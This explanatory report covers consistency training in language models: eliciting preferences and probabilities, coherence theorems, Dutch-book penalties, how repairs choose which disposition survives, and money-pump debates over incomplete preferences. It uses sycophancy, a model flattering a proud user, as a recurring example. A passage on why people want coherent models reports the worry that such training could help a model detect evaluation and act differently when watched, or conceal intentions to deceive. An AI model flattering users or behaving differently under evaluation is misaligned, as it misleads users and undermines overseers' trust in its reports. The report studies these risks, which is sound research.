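# Consistency training in language models and the values it shifts

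## Preferences, probabilities and consistency training: the terms explained

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, and repeating. It produces each answer separately, so its answers can contradict each other. For example, it may pick holiday A over B, B over C, and then C over A. A model is coherent if its answers follow a stated set of rules, such as the laws of probability. Consistency training is any training that rewards a model for giving answers that agree across related prompts, samples or formats, without outside labels for the right answer.

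Changing either side of a contradiction can remove it. Someone who tells their friends they're vegetarian but eats chicken every Sunday at their parents' house could stop eating the chicken or stop calling themselves vegetarian. Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one change over the other. Language models have many such pairs of conflicting dispositions, where a disposition is a tendency to give a certain answer or make a certain choice. When training removes these contradictions, which of the original dispositions does it keep?

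### Reading a preference off a model

The usual way to measure a model's preferences is a forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed the model two at a time as options A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the one it preferred. They ran most prompts ten times, because the same model can answer A on one run and B on the next, then swapped the two options and asked again. The pairwise preference is how often the model picks each option across both orders. If it picks "you receive a pet parrot" in 8 of 10 runs when that option is listed first and 6 of 10 when it is listed second, it prefers the parrot 70% of the time.

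The swap matters because GPT-4o often answered A on pairs where it had no firm preference, whichever outcome was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50–50. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as the model's way of expressing indifference, because the averaged data give a much better fit to the model's other choices. That fit is good evidence that the letter habit is unrelated to the outcomes, but weaker evidence for indifference, since a model with no view about the pair, or one for which the options are not comparable, would produce the same 50–50.

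All this yields stated preferences. To measure revealed ones, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they had chosen. It randomised the tasks' positions and estimated each model's position bias separately to subtract it. *Social Priors* (2026) avoided repeated runs by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B as its first token, again in both orders.

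### Reading a probability off a model

There are also two ways to get a probability from a language model. The first is to ask for a number. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range, as a number between 0 and 1 with four decimal places. The second is to ask a yes/no question and measure the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next token.

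Token likelihoods and stated numbers can give quite different probabilities for the same model. As *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) puts it, "An LLM has no single probability for an answer." Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, whether a label fitted a text and, in a separate request, whether the label did not fit. The two probabilities should sum to one, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 with token likelihoods and 0.122 with stated numbers. With token likelihoods, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Earlier comparisons disagree on which method gives the more trustworthy confidence, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). A claim that a model's probabilities are coherent therefore means little unless it specifies how they were obtained.

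Results also depend on whether the questions were asked in the same chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the probability law being tested in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and law. When all the questions shared one chat, the failure rate dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B failed on only one set. This isn't very surprising, since a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.7 only has to subtract it from one to get the probability that the event won't happen. Agreement between answers that the model gives without seeing the others is harder to achieve, and it is what consistency training mostly targets.

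### The rules that define coherence

Transitivity is the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. For example, if you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, you should prefer tea to juice. If you prefer juice to tea instead, your preferences form a cycle.

Completeness is the rule that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person violates it if they have two job offers, prefer neither, and don't think the two are equally good. A forced-choice prompt can't show this violation directly, because the only allowed answers are A and B.

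A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the tea drinker, it could assign 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to juice. The numbers 100, 5 and 0 would work equally well, since only the order matters. An agent whose preferences form a cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, has no utility function, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

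Models choose noisily, so in practice researchers fit numbers whose distances carry meaning as well. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues use, the chance of picking one option over another depends only on the difference of their utilities:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(x)-U(y))}}$$

If tea, coffee and juice have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, tea beats coffee 73% of the time and juice 88% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues use a similar method that gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. They count preferences as coherent to the degree that the fitted utilities predict the model's choices.

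This report uses four laws of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, so a 30% chance of rain means a 70% chance of no rain. If two events can't both happen, the chance of one or the other is the sum of their chances, so the chance of rolling a one or a two on a fair die is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. A broad event is at least as likely as a narrower one inside it, so rain tomorrow can't be less likely than rain tomorrow morning.

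Answers can follow all of these rules and still be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. They also point out that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to anything worth calling its beliefs.

### The stages of training

A model's dispositions depend on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. Training changes these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence, which begins with pretraining. Over weeks or months, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the predictions are inaccurate. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained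 as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts with target answers. In preference optimisation, somebody marks one of two answers as better, and training makes answers like it more probable. One version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains directly on these pairs of chosen and rejected answers, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. The older approach first builds a separate model of what people like and uses its scores as a reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can also come from a fixed rule, such as a program that checks the answer to a maths problem.

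In practice, developers run these stages in sequence. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 Instruct went through pretraining, two further stages of base-model training, SFT, DPO, and then reinforcement learning with rule-based checks. Consistency training normally comes after pretraining, either mixed with the later stages or as an extra pass at the end.

### The general form of consistency training

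Ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning treat each input separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these methods therefore miss a whole class of faults. Their main example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. A user might ask a model for its opinion of an essay, then ask again and add that they are very proud of the essay. Each reply may look reasonable on its own, and the fault becomes visible only when the two are compared.

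Consistency training builds that comparison into the objective. Take two related inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and sample an answer from the model to each. A consistency function $\phi$ then scores the pair, for example with 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they clash. Training changes the weights $\theta$ so as to raise the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1),\; y_2 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_2)}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

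To be consistent, a model must give the same answer to two wordings of one question and opposite verdicts on a statement and its denial. In some domains a simple program can score this, and in others another language model can.

The basic idea of consistency training is older than language models. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trace it to co-training and self-training, which used agreement between classifiers, or between different views of the data, in place of missing labels. A training target produced by the model itself is called a pseudo-label.

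A model can satisfy the consistency objective alone in useless ways, such as by answering "it depends" to every question so that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards the model for matching known answers or for staying close to an earlier version of itself. A weight sets how much consistency counts relative to this term.

The training recipe, not $\phi$, determines which of the two answers moves, sometimes without anyone having decided it. Pres and colleagues describe the most common recipe as a single round of sampling answers, keeping the ones that pass the consistency check, and fine-tuning on those. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gives an honest verdict 60% of the time on the plain essay prompt and only 20% of the time on the "I'm proud of it" prompt, and flatters the user otherwise. If you randomly pair answers from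 the two prompts, both are honest in 12% of pairs and both are flattering in 32%. A model that learned the matching pairs perfectly would be honest about 27% of the time on both prompts. The user's pride would no longer make any difference, but the model would be less than half as honest on the plain prompt as it was before.

Other recipes hold one answer fixed and train the other towards it, or make a minimal repair by moving the model to the nearest set of answers that satisfies the rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its descriptions of its own rules predict its behaviour. In an example very like the Sunday chicken, the model complies with a request although its stated rule implies that it would not. After training, either the model refuses or its stated rule has become looser. The consistency score is high in both cases, but most developers would prefer one to the other.

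### Why people want coherent models

The most practical reason is predictability. Li and colleagues describe automated systems that act once a probability passes some threshold, for instance by flagging a claim for review. If the model is incoherent, whether the claim is flagged depends on whether someone phrased the question with a "not". Ordinary users face the same problem and are less likely to notice it. Andrews and Sarkar suspect that people who consult a model about a big decision implicitly assume its forecasts are coherent, yet in their tests, mentioning that the requester's phone battery was at 70% made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, add that when several AI agents work together, each has to be predictable enough for the others to plan around it.

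Wang and colleagues warn that a model without stable preferences could also be exploited through a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee that it loses money. Pres and colleagues are more concerned with auditing. They argue that a model that could consistently explain its own behaviour would be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people could use it in settings where today's models are too opaque to trust.

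The LessWrong post *llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try* makes a more speculative case for a pass of fine-tuning on self-coherence, as a counterweight to reinforcement learning. One would generate many variants of a prompt ("Alice and Bob are talking together", "Bob and Alice are talking together") and train the model to behave as similarly as possible on all of them. The training could reduce the KL divergence between the outputs, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, or align the network's internal activations. The author hopes for better generalisation and a more well-rounded persona, but the main argument is about timing. If advanced models are at some point going to reflect on their values and unify them, possibly with catastrophic results, it seems prudent to make that process "as continuous as possible", so that people can catch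 the signs early.

The post doesn't fully support this argument. The argument assumes that the unification produced by fine-tuning resembles the one a model would reach by reflection. Otherwise, observing fine-tuning would teach us little about reflection. The proposed training also only makes a model's answers consistent across different wordings of the same question. A model could achieve this for every question and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

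One commenter on the post asked whether the effect would reach the behaviours that matter for safety or only make the surface text more uniform. They suggested training a small open model for consistency on paraphrases, then checking whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) any better, without having trained it on jailbreaks. Another held that future AIs are dangerous in large part because they're coherent, so this research would let people study such systems earlier but would also bring them about earlier. That commenter favoured using the method on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw) but not in production.

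Pres and colleagues consider the related objection that strong pressure towards consistency across many contexts might push a model to form a stable representation of itself. Such a model could more easily recognise when it is being evaluated and behave accordingly. They still expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, because a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive. That depends on whether training changed the model's self-description or its behaviour, since changing either can make the two match.

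## What coherence theorems settle and what they leave open

Economists and statisticians developed exact tests for coherence long before language models existed. These tests can find any contradiction in a finite set of answers, and some also measure its size, but they help much less in deciding which answer should change.

### Representation theorems

According to a representation theorem, an agent's behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. The objective can be a probability distribution, a utility function, or both. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using these theorems to evaluate and train language models.

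Anyone who always maximises the same utility function will obey the axioms. More usefully, if a model's answers obey the axioms, then maximising some utility function would have produced exactly those answers, whether or not anything inside the network resembles that function. A test of all the axioms is therefore complete, meaning that a model that passes it can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers. A researcher who checks only a few hand-picked rules may miss a contradiction that appears only when ten answers are combined. The full test also needs no answer key, so it suits consistency training.

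Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem for probabilities. When a model gives a probability to each event on a finite list, there is no Dutch book against the model if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of those numbers.

Sydney Afriat's theorem covers choices under a budget. Suppose a model has $10 a day to spend on fruit. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each basket would have cost only $8 on the other day, so each day the model turned down the other day's basket when it could have bought it with $2 left over. If more fruit is better, no utility function produces both choices. Afriat proved that a utility function explains a set of purchases if and only if they contain no loop of this kind, however long. Afriat also proposed measuring how bad a violation is by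 how far the budgets must shrink before the conflict disappears. Here they must shrink to 80%, for a score of 0.8. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in an earlier study, although that study used only two goods at a time and a limited number of budgets.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's theorem covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget among claims that each pay out in one state of the world, such as rain or sun, and it passes the test if a single probability distribution and a single utility function can explain all its purchases. The test rules out ambiguity aversion, which means preferring a known risk to an unknown one. Andrews points out that some people might want that caution in a system facing real uncertainty. Training a model to pass the test would remove this caution as a contradiction, whereas weaker axioms would allow it, so the choice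 of axioms affects which dispositions survive.

### The Dutch-book penalty

Training needs a measure of how incoherent a model is, and de Finetti's theorem supplies one. Let $p_i$ be the probability the model gives to event $E_i$, and let $b_i$ be the amount that a bettor stakes on that event, with a negative number for a bet against it. The penalty is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

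$$L(p) = \max_{b}\; \min_{j}\; \sum_i b_i\left(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega_j) - p_i\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1$$

Here $\omega_j$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega_j)$ is 1 if $E_i$ happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise. Without the cap on stakes, the bettor could double the profit by doubling every bet. This optimisation problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

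Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. The bettor sells half a unit of each bet, collecting 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, and pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains. The guaranteed profit is 0.10, and no other set of bets guarantees more per unit staked, so L(p) is 0.1.

The penalty is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single answer. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result, and Andrews and Sarkar give a similar one. If an opponent picks the worst outcome for the bettor, letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over outcomes instead makes no difference, because no average is worse than the worst case. By the minimax theorem, making the opponent pick first also makes no difference. The bettor then stakes everything on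 the event where the model's probability is furthest from the opponent's, so the opponent's best choice is the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible. In the rain example, that distribution gives 0.6 to rain and 0.4 to no rain, each 0.1 away from the model's answer.

We can infer very little about a model's beliefs from a penalty of zero. The penalty is zero if the model assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation, and also if it assigns 0.01 and 0.99. Even when a model's answers are coherent, they may not settle its other answers. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and wind 0.5 can coherently give both together anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Coherence constrains utility functions just as little. A model that spends its whole budget on lottery tickets every day passes Afriat's test. Andrews accepts that a fully coherent model's probabilities and utilities "could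 be terrible", and proposes the penalties as a supplement to other training signals.

### Four repairs of one forecast

The forecast of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain has infinitely many repairs. Four of them have an obvious rationale:

| Repair | Rain | No rain | Largest change | Total change | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rain answer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
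| Keep the no-rain answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Least squares | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Rescaling (divide both by 1.2) | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.117 | 0.2 | 0.021 |

All four have a penalty of zero, but someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic would care which one the model ended up with.

There is a good argument for repairing the forecast to 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) presents a theorem by Predd and colleagues about proper scoring rules, which score forecasts in a way that rewards people for reporting what they really think. Each such rule has a matching measure of distance, and the coherent forecast nearest to an incoherent one by that measure scores better whatever happens. Under the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, the original forecast scores 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if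 it doesn't (lower is better). The least-squares repair scores 0.32 and 0.72.

That improvement is guaranteed, which is not true of most repairs. Only rain probabilities between about 0.588 and 0.608 beat the original whether or not it rains, and even rescaling falls just outside that range. But the theorem shows only that the repair beats the original forecast, not that it beats other repairs. If the model's rain answer came from a good reading of the weather map and its no-rain answer from a confusing "not" in the question, 0.7 and 0.3 would be the better forecast. It scores 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it doesn't.

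### Three repairs of one cycle

Preferences raise the same problem, with the difference that a small repair can turn a choice around completely. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, and reversing any one of them breaks it:

| Choice reversed | Resulting ranking | Cost in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B (90%) | B, C, A | 2.20 |
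| B over C (80%) | C, A, B | 1.39 |
| C over A (60%) | A, B, C | 0.41 |

The log-odds of a choice made with probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. In the Bradley–Terry model this is the difference in utility between the two options, so it measures how far training has to shift a preference before it reverses. Reversing two choices also produces a ranking, but always takes a larger total change in log-odds than reversing only the weaker of the two. The minimal repair is therefore to reverse the weakest preference, C over A, which gives the ranking A, B, C.

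The weakest preference can still be important. Suppose A is keeping the user happy, B is giving a short answer, and C is admitting a mistake. Of the model's three preferences, most developers would insist on keeping only the one for admitting a mistake over keeping the user happy, but the minimal repair removes it because it is the weakest.

Counting reversals also understates the damage. If you fit a Bradley–Terry model to these three percentages, giving each pair equal weight, the ranking is again A, B, C. But the fitted probability of choosing A over B is only 63%, down from 90%, and that of choosing B over C is only 53%, down from 80%. The utility difference between A and C must equal the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so the fit weakens the two strong preferences to accommodate the weak one that contradicts them. A language model trained to match those utilities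 would keep the direction of both strong preferences but lose most of their strength.

### Minimal by which measure, and over which questions?

Whether a repair is minimal depends on how you measure change. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, show that the limit on stakes in the betting game already determines this choice. If the bettor's stakes can add up to at most one unit, the guaranteed profit equals the largest single change, as above. If each stake can be at most one unit, the profit equals the total change. Measured by total change, every forecast from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 is a minimal repair, including all four in the table.

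Hess and Levine prove that a broad family of other measures, including squared error, always has exactly one minimum, but the minimum depends on which measure is used. KL divergence from the repaired forecast to the original gives 0.604 and 0.396, while KL divergence in the other direction agrees with least squares on 0.6 and 0.4. The difference is small here but grows when some of the probabilities are extreme, because the first direction gives confident answers more influence. De Bona and Finger also allow explicit confidence weights, so that changing a trusted answer is penalized more. This seems sensible, but coherence does not determine the weights.

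The repair depends on which questions are asked as well as on the measure used. Asking the model about rain twice and getting 0.7 both times moves the least-squares repair from 0.6 to 0.633, even though neither the weather nor the model has changed. Hess and Levine give the example of a meteorologist who states the chances of rain and clouds. If the chance of sun follows from those numbers, stating it adds no information, but it can still shift the repair. They argue that a good method for combining experts' forecasts should ignore such redundant statements.

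How often each comparison appears in the training data can also change a ranking. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) look for the ranking closest to a person's inconsistent choices, weighting each choice by its frequency in the data. When all pairs appear equally often, this method also gives the ranking A, B, C for the three options above. But suppose the training data ask about C and A four times as often as about each other pair. Reversing the preference for B over C is then the smallest change that removes the inconsistency, both by their measure and by log-odds, and the ranking becomes C, A, B. Whoever assembled the prompts would have determined this ranking, even if they weren't thinking about preferences.

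Other methods ignore how often each choice is made, and they can produce very different rankings. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, a person nearly always picks x over y and y over z, but on rare occasions picks z over x, or picks y when all three are available. Their method ranks x first, then y, then z. One rival rule puts z above x because the person never chose x when z was available, and another puts y above x.

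Developers cannot avoid the problem by asking the model every question. De Bona and Finger, as well as Dragonevskiy, note that checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large set. The linear program is quick relative to the number of outcomes, but 30 yes/no events can combine into more than a billion outcomes, so any practical training run enforces coherence on small groups of questions that somebody picked.

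### What a training loss does instead

Everything above assumes that someone computes the minimal repair and then applies it, as some of the algorithms discussed later do. Ordinary training only lowers a loss step by step. A pure coherence loss is the same for every coherent set of answers, so which set the model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

The rain forecast shows how much the training method can affect the result. Suppose that each answer depends on one adjustable number, its log-odds, and that training lowers L(p) in tiny steps. The model ends up at about 0.61 for rain and 0.39 for no rain, because an equal push moves an answer near 0.5 further than a more confident one. The common recipe from the previous section instead fine-tunes on the pairs of sampled answers that agree. If the model answers "yes" to rain 70% of the time and "yes" to no rain 50% of the time, 35%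 of pairs agree on rain and 15% agree on no rain. Matching these pairs gives 0.7 and 0.3, leaving the rain answer unchanged because a 50–50 answer to the other question agrees equally often with "yes" and "no" to rain.

In a real network, the two answers share most of their weights with each other and with everything else the model does, so the smallest change to the weights could be a large change to the answers. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on a Dutch-book penalty alongside an ordinary loss for answering factual questions. Two of the four runs became coherent but less accurate. Dragonevskiy identified two forms of collapse, one in which the model gave every claim a probability of 0.5 and another in which it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts. Adding a term that tied the probabilities to known truths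 mostly fixed this, which fits Andrews's view that the penalty can't work alone.

### Should language models be coherent at all?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether there is anything wrong with an incoherent model. They distinguish irrational things, which fall short of the norms of rationality, from arational things, to which those norms don't apply. For example, a person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational, while a toaster is arational.

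Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models are generally arational. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. In their view, a pretrained model's internal states are more like imagining in this respect. The states serve to help predict text, and they can do this well or badly regardless of whether they are true. Since that text contains contradictions, requiring the model to be coherent would conflict with predicting it.

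Fine-tuning can change this. If it rewards truthful answers, they argue, tracking the truth becomes part of the internal states' function, and the states can count as beliefs. The goal of accuracy then makes coherence a norm, because for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent one that is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be, as 0.6 and 0.4 were in the rain example. To define a model's degree of belief in a claim, they use the yes/no method but count every way of agreeing or disagreeing and leave out evasive replies. This definition doesn't require the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation to sum to one, so a model can break the norm.

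A theorem of Dragonevskiy's supports what Hofweber and colleagues say about base models. Suppose half of a body of text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from an author who denies it. The one who asserts it writes formally 70% of the time, and the one who denies it does so 30% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one. More data or a larger model won't close the gap, because style is evidence about who is writing. Hofweber and colleagues also suggest that contradictory text could lead a base model to give both a claim and its negation a probability above 50%. But disagreement between authors isn't enough to cause this, because in any single context a mixture of coherent authors is also coherent. Either some authors must contradict themselves, or the wording of the question must hint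 at who is speaking.

The evidence on fine-tuned models is less encouraging. In a comparison run without any Dutch-book penalty, Dragonevskiy trained the same small Qwen model only to answer factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 86%, but its median incoherence between claims and their negations also rose, from 0.24 to 0.33. Developers therefore can't count on training for truth to produce coherence. The result doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, since people can be subject to a norm and still break it. They also point out that a contradiction in a fine-tuned model is hard to interpret, because it could be a failure of rationality or a success at learning contradictory text. Telling the two apart would require pretraining a model on text whose consistency the researchers control.

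I think the weakest step in the argument is the one from fine-tuning to truth. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, but they also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. If training determines what a model's internal states are for, then a model whose raters enjoyed flattery has states that are partly for flattery. If that model judged an essay harshly when it was anonymous and kindly when its proud author shared it, the two judgments would contradict each other, yet both would serve purposes that training gave them.

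The Dutch book argument has difficulties of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned only in passing that incoherent people are open to Dutch books, and philosophers still debate whether any version of the argument is cogent. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* adds that the theorems behind both the betting and the accuracy arguments have several possible interpretations, which makes it less clear what the arguments establish. Language models raise a further problem, because bets pay out on events, but a model might attach its probabilities to particular descriptions and so give different numbers to two names for one event. Filbry and colleagues point out that the axioms would then have nothing to constrain.

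A more practical case for coherence doesn't require models to have beliefs. Dragonevskiy notes that in deployment, a user's choice of wording or format is no evidence of whether a claim is true, so the answer shouldn't depend on it. Andrews assigns the model one role for each batch of questions and tests for consistency only within that role. It isn't obvious that a model playing a cautious doctor should agree with one playing an optimistic investor. On this view, people want coherence from a model for their own purposes, and those purposes can help them choose between repairs.

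The case for coherence is weaker for preferences than for beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues discuss only beliefs, and their accuracy argument has no obvious counterpart for a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because those preferences can't be accurate or inaccurate. Andrews also acknowledges that some researchers doubt that rational-choice theory is the right framework for language models at all. Training cycles or gaps out of a model's preferences needs a different justification. The usual one is that an agent with such preferences will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards.

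## Whether a rational agent must be able to compare everything

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can lose money through a series of trades they want to make, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose they start with a cup of tea. A trader swaps the tea for juice, the juice for coffee and the coffee for tea, charging 10 cents each time. The drinker now has the same cup of tea and 30 cents less.

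Some people think a similar argument shows that it is irrational to have gaps in preferences, meaning pairs of options that an agent can't compare. If they are right, training that fills a model's gaps corrects a fault, but otherwise it adds preferences that rationality doesn't require.

### Four states behind one answer

Suppose Maya has job offers from an orchestra and a law firm. When pressed to choose, she says "the orchestra". She may clearly prefer it, or she may be indifferent because she considers the two offers equally good. She may find them incomparable, neither preferring one nor considering them equal. Or she may be unsure of her own values: one job would suit her better, but she doesn't know which. Asking her many times would reveal a clear preference, but the other three states can all produce a 50–50 split.

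The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from incomparability. Suppose the orchestra raises its salary by $500, and Maya prefers the new offer to the old one. If she was indifferent between the old offer and the law firm's, she should now choose the orchestra. If she still has no preference between the orchestra and the law firm, she wasn't indifferent before the raise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding one bill to either pot settles the first choice, but adding one to the egg or the album may not settle the second.

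The test can give the wrong result when people don't notice small differences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) distinguish this limitation from true incomparability in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Suppose Maya values the orchestra offer at $60,000 and the law offer at $60,300, but only notices differences above $400. She notices a $500 raise when she compares the two orchestra offers. But the improved offer is only $200 ahead of the law firm's, so she still has no preference between the jobs, even though she values both on a single scale. Testing a $500 raise from the law firm instead would reveal her preference, because it would put that offer $800 ahead. If Maya notices each raise on its own but neither breaks the tie, no single scale with a fixed threshold can explain her answers.

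The test also relies on other rules of rationality. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which the test reveals incompleteness. If a language model violates transitivity, its failure to respond to an improvement may be another inconsistency rather than a sign that its preferences are incomplete.

Uncertainty is harder to tell apart from incomparability. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would still have been hard if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute and how much his mother would suffer. A minority of philosophers reply that a ranking exists in such cases but people don't know it. Behaviour won't necessarily settle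 this. If Maya is unsure of her values but averages over the possibilities, a small raise will tip an exact tie, as it would if she were indifferent. If she refuses to average, the raise may not tip it.

### The money pump for completeness

The standard source for the argument is Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In the simplest version, Maya holds the orchestra offer. A recruiter offers to swap it for the law job, and then to swap back for a $100 fee. Neither swap goes against her preferences, because she can't compare the two jobs even when one comes with a $100 fee. If she accepts both, she has paid $100 for a job she already had. But unlike the tea drinker, who wants to make every trade, she could just as well stop after the first swap.

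Gustafsson therefore builds a version that forces the agent to lose money. It relies on a rule of precaution, which says that an agent who can keep something shouldn't give it up for a later choice between a worse version of it and an alternative she doesn't prefer to that worse version. The argument for this rule comes from the simple pump. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because Maya pays for what she could have had for free. If her preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because the free orchestra job is no longer available by then and only the remaining options should matter, so it must be the first. The rationality of a choice can't depend on what Maya does later, so the first swap is irrational even if she would have kept the law job.

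Now suppose the recruiter makes up to four offers, which Maya knows in advance. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestra job minus $100 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Orchestra job minus $200 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Law job | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Law job minus $100 | Orchestra job |

Maya reasons backwards from offer 4, which she could accept or refuse. At offer 3, she can take the law job for free or move on to a choice that might leave her with a worse version of it, so precaution requires her to accept. Offer 2 is therefore in effect a choice between the orchestra job minus $200 and the law job, and she could choose either. At offer 1, paying $100 protects her from ending up $200 down, so precaution requires her to pay. She loses $100, although refusing all four offers would have cost her nothing.

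Maya's preferences can be complete in this sense even if she hasn't thought about every pair of jobs. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A calculator can work out sums it doesn't store, and a language model could likewise have complete preferences over options it has never encountered.

### Refusing what is worse than an option already passed up

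Thornley replies that an agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, Maya gives up the free orchestra job, so she won't later accept the same job with a fee. In the longer pump, she can safely refuse everything. She won't pay $100 for the law job at offer 4 because she turned it down at offer 3, when it was free.

This policy never forces her to act against a preference. Suppose it rules out option B because she passed up a better option A, which leaves only C. Choosing C would go against a preference only if she preferred B to C. But then she would prefer A to both, and she wouldn't have given it up for them. Thornley's proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows which trades are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices.

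The tea drinker can't avoid paying in this way. Suppose the trader first asks for ten cents to go away. If the drinker refuses, the trader offers coffee for the tea, and if they refuse that too, juice for the tea. The drinker would accept the juice at the end, so the second offer is a choice between coffee and juice, and they would take the coffee. The first offer is then a choice between tea minus ten cents and coffee, so they pay the ten cents. To keep the tea for free, they would have to refuse all three offers, including the juice, which they prefer to the tea.

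Gustafsson concedes that the argument for completeness fails if rationality requires people to stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it, but doubts that rationality requires this. By offer 4 the free law job is gone, so Maya's earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. Gustafsson sees no reason why that refusal should stop her from taking a slightly worse law job when she doesn't prefer the orchestra to it.

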